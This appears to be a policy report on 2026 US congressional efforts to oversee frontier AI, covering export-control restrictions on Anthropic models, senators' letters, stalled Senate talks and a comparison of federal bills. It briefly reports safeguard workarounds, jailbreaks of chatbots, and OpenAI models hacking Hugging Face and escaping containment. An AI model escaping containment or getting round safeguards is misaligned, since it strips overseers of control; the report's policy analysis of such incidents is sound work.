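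The Commerce Department's action on 12 June was the clearest sign that the administration's policy was not entirely voluntary. Officials told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Researchers at Amazon had warned the government of a possible way around Fable's safeguards, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the workaround was.

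Four House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June. Three of them, Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Scott Franklin, had served on the House task force, and the fourth was Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. They asked for answers by the end of the following week on what analysis officials had done, whether Anthropic's models could do things other models could not, and what "principled distinctions" the department drew between developers.

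The question was sensible because people can get around the safeguards on most models, as GAO's investigators had done with four chatbots that spring. If a single weakness justifies taking a model offline, officials could do this to almost any model, so it matters a great deal which one they choose.

The department restored some partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, after private negotiations. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after its own talks with the administration.

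### The senators' nine questions

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, sent nine questions to six senior officials in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could appeal. They also asked about cases where officials threaten export controls while asking a developer, formally or informally, to change a model. The senators wanted to know the legal basis for such requests and how the government records them.

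The letter gave officials 30 days to reply and asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. This format was practical because senators could have used the main answer in public debate over a bill, while officials could have kept sensitive details in the annex.

The senators' economic argument is less certain. They wrote that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that the unpredictability made matters worse, but told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The senators' argument about Congress's role is stronger. Export controls rest on powers that Congress delegated, so the senators said the executive branch must keep Congress informed about how it uses them.

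There is no public report of a substantive reply to the House letter or the senators' letter, though officials may have answered privately.

### Schumer's request

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, now the Senate's Democratic minority leader, asked senior administration officials to give all senators a classified briefing on three subjects, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

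- **Testing before deployment.** Schumer asked for an account of the unpublished framework, of how officials assess severe risks and of the safeguards in place.
- **Technology and China.** He asked what the administration was doing to keep advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and other critical technology out of China. Developers need large numbers of such chips to train frontier models.
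- **AI-enabled cyberattacks.** He asked how the government would defend hospitals, water systems, energy grids, schools, election systems and telecommunications networks.

The second and third subjects suit a classified briefing well, because officials might have to explain how they know about a smuggling route or which water systems an attacker could shut down. The case for a classified briefing is weaker for the testing framework. If part of it is unclassified, officials could describe that part in an open hearing. If senators heard everything together in a secure room, they might not know which parts they could repeat, and some would probably say nothing to be safe.

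Schumer did not name the officials he wanted, announce a date or propose new legislation with the request. He said Congress might have to act if the administration did not. He could only request a briefing in 2026, whereas in July 2023, as majority leader under a Democratic president, he had secured one of this kind.

As of early December, there was no public report that the briefing had taken place. It may have taken place unreported, but a meeting open to 100 senators would be hard to hide. Reporters knew about the 2023 session in advance and interviewed senators afterwards.

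### The autumn letters

Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had organised the 2023 forums with Schumer, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio ten days after Schumer's request. He wanted the National Security Council to hold regular, official talks with AI companies and cybersecurity specialists, so that the government would better understand how AI threatens national security, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026). The talks were meant to inform the executive branch, and would have helped Congress only if officials later told it what they had learned.

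*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked in October about the industry's influence on the still-unreleased framework. They had reason to ask, because three companies had edited a draft of rules for testing their own products. But only documents such as the drafts and the companies' comments could show whether those edits weakened the framework.

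### What Congress can do when officials decline

Congress has stronger tools than letters, but most of them need a majority.

| Tool | Who can use it | Main weakness | Reported use in this dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or request for a briefing | Any member | No legal force | Several, from both parties |
| Statutory request to an agency | Any five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, or seven of House Oversight | Courts have not settled whether members can enforce it | None |
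| Hearing or subpoena | A committee, usually through its chair | Officials can claim executive privilege, and lawsuits are slow | Elizabeth Warren asked for a hearing |
| Funding condition | Both chambers, in a law | The president can veto it | None |
| Hold on a nominee | Any senator | The majority can use floor time to overcome it | None |
| Reporting duty | Both chambers, in a law | The president can veto it, and agencies may report late or say little | Not enacted for the framework |

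In June, Warren wanted the Senate Banking Committee to question Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick about AI policy. As the committee's senior minority member, she could not call them herself, so she wrote to the chairman (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Republicans chaired every committee in 2026. Several Republican members also had questions about the administration's policy, but there is no report that a chair issued a subpoena for the framework.

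Even a subpoena might not have produced it quickly. If an official defies one, the chamber can vote to refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department answers to the same president as the official. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but the law that allows this does not cover executive officials who refuse by claiming a governmental privilege with the executive branch's authorisation.

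Democrats could make the statutory request in the table even in the minority. Under a 1928 law, executive agencies "shall submit" information when enough members of either committee ask for it. The five senators who wrote in August did not cite this law. It might not cover offices inside the White House, but it could have supported a request to the Treasury or the Commerce Department.

Funding conditions have worked best when lawmakers put them in bills that have to pass. The defence act for fiscal 2026, for example, held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over video of military strikes on boats. A similar clause could withhold part of the White House cyber office's money until committees receive the framework. A permanent duty to report test results would be more useful, because Congress would not have to repeat the argument for each new model.

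A nomination may give senators their next chance to ask for the framework. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House fired Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in November. His office had helped develop the framework and had refused to release documents about it. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton is running the office while Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, seeks confirmation. The Senate Homeland Security Committee handled Cairncross's nomination in 2025. Maggie Hassan will chair that committee from January and, if the Senate has not confirmed Davies by then, could ask for the framework before scheduling a vote. The administration could also leave Clayton in place for a time and send nothing.

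## Warnings, party leaders' positions and the stalled Senate talks of September 2026

Schumer requested a classified briefing in a week when many members of Congress were already alarmed. Days earlier, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was supporting a draft bill on frontier models, and Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged for three prominent researchers to brief his colleagues. By 29 September the bill's negotiators said their talks had stalled.

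### The insiders' warnings

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September. In a widely read post on X, he said that neither company was taking the dangers seriously and that a pause in AI development could be a solution. He warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction, according to IAPP. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several other current and former employees of the two companies also expressed their fears publicly.

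Coxon sacrificed a job at a leading laboratory when he resigned, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because many colleagues who had seen the same systems stayed. Legislators could not check a forecast of extinction the way GAO's investigators had checked the chatbots' plans.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited firmer evidence, the summer's hacks, when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme. They said the hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had joked in 2023 that AI might kill us, planned to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce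 an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of these bills to advance.

The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the November election. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican on the main House bill, doubted that a few more weeks in September would be the "catalyst" for legislation.

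### Sanders's private briefing

On 10 August, Sanders, a Vermont independent, wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that their companies were losing control of AI, "with potentially cataclysmic results" (Sanders, 2026). He was already proposing legislation to pause its development. In September, he told fellow senators that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" and invited them to a private briefing, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026).

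He scheduled it for 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. on 16 September, with three speakers:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause.
- Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

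The briefing did take place. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Fox Business called it bipartisan and reported that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. There is no public list of the senators who attended and no public account of what each speaker argued or how senators of either party responded, so the briefing is less well documented than even Schumer's closed forums.

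The speakers probably told senators much the same as they have said in public. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that at a public panel Sanders held in April, Tegmark said his own estimate was higher, and all four panellists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated. After the September briefing, Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and in June Altman had asked Congress to reject a similar rule for AI models.

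Senators had heard a little about the hack from Altman, whose company was responsible for it, and could now question Cotra, who had studied it from outside the company. Because the session was not classified, they could also check her answers with other experts.

The choice of speakers was one-sided, however. Sanders announced no one from an AI company and no one who thinks the danger is exaggerated, while Schumer's forum on catastrophic risk had included both. A Republican who suspected Sanders of wanting to halt the industry had an easy reason to discount his panel or stay away. The one-hour session would also have left each of the three speakers about 20 minutes, including questions from senators.

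The day before, Sanders had spoken at a public conference in Washington that also featured Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). A week after the briefing, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders had favoured a ban before the briefing, so its purpose was probably more to persuade his colleagues than to help him decide what to propose.

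### What the leaders said

The president and the leaders of both parties took positions within a few days. Most of the statements below come from *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Schumer made his statement when he requested the classified briefing.

| Leader | Post in September 2026 | Date | Position |
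|---|---|---|---|
| John Thune, Republican | Senate majority leader | 14 September | Guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", with a "light touch" |
| Mike Johnson, Republican | Speaker of the House | 14 September | "We may need to do something", but guardrails already exist and corporate responsibility is "a big part of this" |
| Hakeem Jeffries, Democrat | House minority leader | Reported 14 September | "Slow down the pace of development" to avoid a possible catastrophe |
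| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | Senate minority leader | 14 September | Congress may have to act if the administration does not |
| Donald Trump, Republican | President | 14 September | The only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president |

Thune knew more about AI than most of his colleagues. He had chaired the Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI, and had worked on AI legislation for years. He told reporters that AI carried "potential consequential risks", though he thought some people always described the worst case. He politely disagreed with the president, who wanted sole authority over AI, saying "Congress has a job to do."

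Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Two days later he said that companies "can self-police" and could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. He has said on a podcast that he has never used an AI chatbot.

Johnson's main argument was that Congress is "not the expert on this subject", because its members are not in the laboratories with the developers. This is true, and every briefing in 2026 was meant to reduce that lack of expertise. But it doesn't follow that companies should regulate themselves. Congress could send government testers into the laboratories or subpoena the results. His reasoning would also apply to aircraft and medicines, which Congress regulates through agencies that employ specialists.

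Jeffries cited Lori Trahan's work as an example of what House Democrats were doing about AI, but the bill she wrote with Obernolte would do less than he had asked for. It might delay some releases but would not limit the pace of development. Some Democrats also disliked its override of state laws.

Trump went furthest, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The government had used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline, but those controls do not require developers to test models or report accidents.

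Thune could bring a bill to the Senate floor, but Johnson decided what the House would vote on and Trump could veto the result. A Republican senator who voted for new duties on AI companies in September would have defied the president weeks before an election, for a bill the House had no plans to take up.

### From momentum to standstill

The Senate bill predated the warnings, as Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had won committee approval for a similar bill in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, was working with them on the new version. According to IAPP, he was reportedly considering a markup of AI bills on 29 July and had told Politico in June that he would choose bills according to "what bipartisan agreement and consensus can be reached". That day passed without an agreed text. On 30 July Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance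 a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

Cruz was an unlikely partner. Axios (2024) reported that in December 2024 he and a few other Republicans kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. One measure would have authorised the AI Safety Institute in law. It had support from both parties and from industry, but Cruz saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. At a markup he had tried to replace it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him.

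The negotiations can be followed almost day by day through September.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 10 September | The three senators may introduce their bill as early as the following week |
| 11 September | Negotiators disagree over how far the bill should go |
| 12 September | Thune and Klobuchar discuss the bill by telephone on a Saturday night |
| 14 September | Thune hopes to introduce it "soon" |
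| 15 September | Thune is waiting to see "if it gets any traction"; Cruz asks, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" |
| 19 September | Klobuchar is still negotiating with Republicans |
| 29 September | Cruz and Klobuchar say the talks are at a standstill |

Gold (2026) gave the optimistic account of 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. People who knew about the talks said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill, and that no other AI safety bill had a realistic chance before the election. Klobuchar had promised a bill in July, so the resignation can only have made an existing effort more urgent. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) predicted a "rocky road ahead", though the bill remained the most likely route to action that year.

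The draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps against them, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). Negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The parties were bargaining over stronger federal powers in exchange for preemption, and each had reason to fear conceding too much.

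Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, though she had commented on the bill earlier. She opposed a light-touch approach and objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On 15 September she told the Senate that she wanted independent testing and "real safeguards". The same day John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no solution ready for a vote, and mentioned the short time available and the Senate's other priorities. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut" on the morning of Sanders's briefing.

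On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session. As chairman he could probably have pushed a Republican bill through his committee without Democratic votes, but it would then have needed some to reach 60 on the Senate floor.

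Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were reportedly close to proposing their bill when disagreements with the AI developer Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed this from an undated Punchbowl headline. The report is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, a company that the bill would regulate had enough influence to delay it.

### The White House meeting and Warner's bill

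On the day the standstill became public, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei of Anthropic and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Johnson had said that he and Trump were "summoning" the industry's leaders.

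Afterwards Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" and further deliberation, but no legislation. He praised a statement of principles that described companies' internal controls and reviews. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

That afternoon the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" signed by Trump and the executives. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps for doing so. It also said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. This was a small concession from Trump, who two weeks earlier had dismissed any guardrail but himself. But it gave Congress no deadline, and a sceptical legislator could now argue for waiting to see whether the voluntary steps worked.

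In the Senate, Mark Warner of Virginia asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill, not yet numbered, that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible" and said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still.

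Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, though he said he shared the concern about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and insisted that a federal standard deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also said that Congress should not legislate hastily or "in a closed manner", although he was negotiating his own bill in private.

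Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of profit. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could later turn into law. In an article published that day, Hawley called for compulsory testing before release. So Republicans were divided too, and neither Cruz nor Thune could promise Klobuchar a fixed number of votes.

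### The election and the weeks after it

News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September that only a measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the election. Schatz thought the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe and otherwise take up AI in the lame duck session, which Cruz had also named as the time for a markup. As of early December, no bill from the talks had become law.

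Democrats won the Senate in the November election and will control it from January, so Thune will no longer decide which bills reach the floor and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee's chair. Cantwell, who opposed the light-touch approach Thune wanted, would normally be next in line for the chair. Sponsors of unfinished bills will have to reintroduce them in that committee.

This gives Republicans a reason to settle before January, while Cruz still controls the text. Democrats have a reason to wait, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. In the House, Ted Lieu privately suggested to Democratic leaders in September that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the majority.

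### Missing knowledge or missing agreement

If a lack of knowledge stopped the bill, senators who learned more should have moved closer to supporting one. There is some evidence that lawmakers knew too little about AI. Johnson said this of Congress, and Kight and colleagues noted that many lawmakers had little experience with the technology. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. Sanders's briefing was the next day, so a Republican who skipped it may have gone through an alarming fortnight without seriously discussing the subject with colleagues.

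The senators who failed to agree were among the best informed in the chamber. Thune and Klobuchar had written AI legislation before, Cruz chaired the responsible committee, and Cantwell had chaired it before him. Cruz attributed the delay to a lack of bipartisan agreement, not to unsettled science or a need for another briefing. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, likewise found "little agreement on what action to take".

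The central dispute was also old, as Cruz had been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. In the spring of 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, objected that states had a right to protect people while there were no federal protections, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The hacks and the insiders' warnings came later, and in late September Cruz and the Democrats were still arguing about preemption. A senator could not decide whether California or Congress should make the rules just by learning more about what models can do.

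September's events are an imperfect test because the warnings were mostly about how great the danger was. They could persuade a senator that Congress should act, which Warner's remarks suggest many already believed, but they gave much less guidance on what a bill should require. The approaching election also makes it hard to attribute the stalled talks to either explanation alone. Even if senators had agreed, they would have had only about two weeks to pass a bill before the Senate left, and the House had already gone.

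The lack of agreement therefore explains the standstill better, but the two problems overlapped. Johnson thought the industry's warnings were overstated and Trump called them a hoax, so both were partly disputing facts. If government testers had published what they found in the latest models, both men would have had a harder time defending their views.

Warner's bill would have given its safety board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, while Trump's executive order provided for access up to 30 days before release to partners. Because the testing framework was still unpublished, senators also had little evidence for choosing either figure.

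## The federal bills of late 2026 compared

The Senate negotiators' talks stalled in September before they had published a bill, but other members of Congress had their own proposals. By early December there were at least six plans for general rules on frontier AI. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), counted three as major: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block a dangerous model and leave stronger state laws in force.

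### Six proposals and their sponsors

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. Obernolte introduced a 74-page bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, with a narrower override and stronger outside checks. The bill is H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

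Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the first draft so that members could develop a better one, and credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Both versions are public, unlike the content of that spring's private briefings. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, points out that the bill kept none of the June draft's language protecting whistleblowers across the whole industry. Trahan revised the bill again in November, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

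Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers and was still "far from an expert".

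The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Transformer describes a plan to station government evaluators inside AI companies and to make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties.

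Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would create a compulsory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The draft by Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune is known only from press reports. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI.

| Proposal | Regulator | Check on a model | Power to stop it | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
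|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce under secretary | Outside audits and, for the largest developers, licensed verifiers | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | July text overrides state rules on the same subjects; November revision leaves stronger ones | Introduced 23 July, revised in November, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Government approval before release | Regulator can refuse approval | Leaves stronger laws | Introduced 3 December |
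| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block a model or require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger laws | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Compulsory federal evaluation | Developers who do not take part may not deploy | No override | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune | Not public | Developers assess and report serious risks | Government can block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Unintroduced; talks stalled in September |
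| Sanders–Casar | New Department of AI | Ban instead of a test | The law itself forbids the system | No override reported | Introduced September, not passed |

### Which developers a bill covers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both start from the same computation threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations. The House text then sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. A "large" one has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

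Officials would need little knowledge of AI to sort companies into tiers, because developers can get their computation figures from their training records and accountants can check the financial figures. But a company leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both financial tests. A start-up that raised $4 billion, spent $3 billion of it on training and sold almost nothing would stay in that tier because its revenue is too small. It would not have to publish a safety framework, though its model might be as capable as any other company's.

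The systems covered by Sanders and Casar's ban are harder to define. Reason reported in November that the ban would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and argued that this would criminalise models already in use. Officials would need a test to distinguish forbidden traits from ordinary improvements, and developers, agencies and universities have not agreed on one.

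### Who regulates

Under the July text, the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security without a Senate vote. That officer would receive incident reports, license outside verifiers and write the detailed rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the post, although most of the rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law.

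The bill gives the new office no budget except registration fees to cover the cost of registration. It also doesn't assign any task by name to the model testers already at the Commerce Department. An under secretary could borrow those testers, but would otherwise have six months to hire people who can say what a competent safety framework contains, and most of those people work for the developers.

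Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department is reasonable. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's largest computers and employ scientists with security clearances. These scientists could judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, which the members of Congress who watched the spring demonstrations could not. They have less expertise in how a model deceives its developer or escapes a test.

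A new department, as Sanders and Casar propose, could hire for exactly this work. It would also take longest to start.

### Who checks the model, and against what

The July version of FRONTIER has two outside checks. Once a year, every large developer must hire an auditor to find out whether it followed its own safety framework. An auditor can do much of this from documents and interviews, for example by checking whether the developer ran the tests its framework requires.

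The very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the under secretary licenses. It must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and must report at least every six months. Under the July text's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

This is sensible as a principle but very difficult to measure. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year, and the disaster it might cause would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of that disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 500, the expected loss is $2 billion and it fails. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, because no existing test can establish which probability is right. The disaster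 has never happened, and the safeguards, the attackers and the model all keep changing.

Approval by a government agency, as in the MONITOR Act, doesn't remove this difficulty, but it has the judgment made by officials whom Congress can question. The SAFE AI Act would station evaluators inside companies, which would improve their access more than the standard they judge by. They could see failed tests and early versions that a company would never bring to a review. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in the federal programme and hand over what it needs, including the model itself, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That would give testers the material, but the bill doesn't make release depend on a good result. The Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within a year.

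The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities may grow would require even more knowledge. An agency can't cap the rate of growth without deciding how to measure capability, which is hard because a model can improve a lot at hacking while barely changing at biology. Developers hold the most detailed measurements, and any limit would give them a reason to choose the ones that show slower growth.

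### What developers must report

Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one happened. These incidents include theft of a model's weights and harm from a catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

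"Loss of control" also counts. The July text is broader here than California's law, which requires developers to report an escape only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. But the bill doesn't define the phrase. An engineer who finds that a model worked around a network restriction for ten minutes would have to decide whether that was a loss of control or a misconfiguration, and only the developer would have the logs needed to check that decision.

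The hack also led Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to propose adding language on containing models, and he wanted a markup in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer is testing it, for example by cutting off the internet and giving it no working passwords. The July text requires protection for a model's weights and reports on risks from internal use, but has no specific rule on containment.

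Such a rule could forbid live internet access during dangerous tests. An inspector could check that fairly easily, although a test of how a model behaves online may need some access. The rule could instead require "adequate" isolation, but then someone has to know how a capable agent might get out. The developers' security engineers know most about that, and after the summer's incidents even they had reason to doubt their knowledge. Transformer describes the November revision as setting no binding safety standards, so the revision probably doesn't contain the stricter kind of rule.

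Large developers would also summarise the risks from models used only by their own staff, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the under secretary. Congress would receive only an annual report, starting in 2028, with the incidents anonymised and combined. A committee could learn how many losses of control there had been, but not whether most of them happened at one company.

### State law and liability

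The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the state laws that the July version targeted: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That version would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still have protected children, enforced general laws and regulated how businesses use AI. The override covered less than the one in the June draft, but it had no end date, whereas the June override would have lasted three years.

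State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. This was a real concession, because states would not have had to rely on the federal government to act. By November the sponsors had gone further and left stronger state laws in place, so the companies would no longer get the single national rule that many of them wanted most.

The proposals differ widely on liability. The July text sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day but gives injured people no new right to sue a developer. It also makes licensed verifiers immune from nearly all claims over a disaster involving a model they assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be the only way to attract verifiers when the potential damages are so large, but it also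 removes a strong reason for them to be careful.

Stan reported that the Senate draft contained a "duty of care" for AI companies. Under such a duty, a court decides whether the developer took the precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken. Judges would have to learn what those precautions are from expert witnesses, and in an industry of five or six companies, those companies' own conduct defines normal practice. The SAFE AI Act uses a more specific test, whether a model took an unintended action. A victim would still need the developer's records to show which model acted and what its developer had intended.

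### Keeping the rules current

Under the July text, the under secretary must review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years, but can only raise them. The drafters seem to have worried that growth would bring ordinary companies under the bill. It is at least as likely that the computation threshold will prove too high. As training methods improve, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may become dangerous, and the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

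The requirements for safety frameworks are easier to change. The under secretary must review them every year and can tighten them by regulation, after public notice and comment. This gives outside specialists a regular chance to correct mistakes, whereas they have little chance to do so when a committee gives 24 hours' notice of a markup.

### A model that passes a hacking threshold

An invented case makes the practical differences between the bills easier to see. Suppose each bill is fully in force and Northlight is a very large developer. On 3 March its staff find that a newly trained model takes over a mock company network in six attempts out of ten. Northlight's own framework treats five successes in ten as dangerous. The company wants to use the model internally at once, give it to 20 security partners on 1 April and sell it from 1 May.

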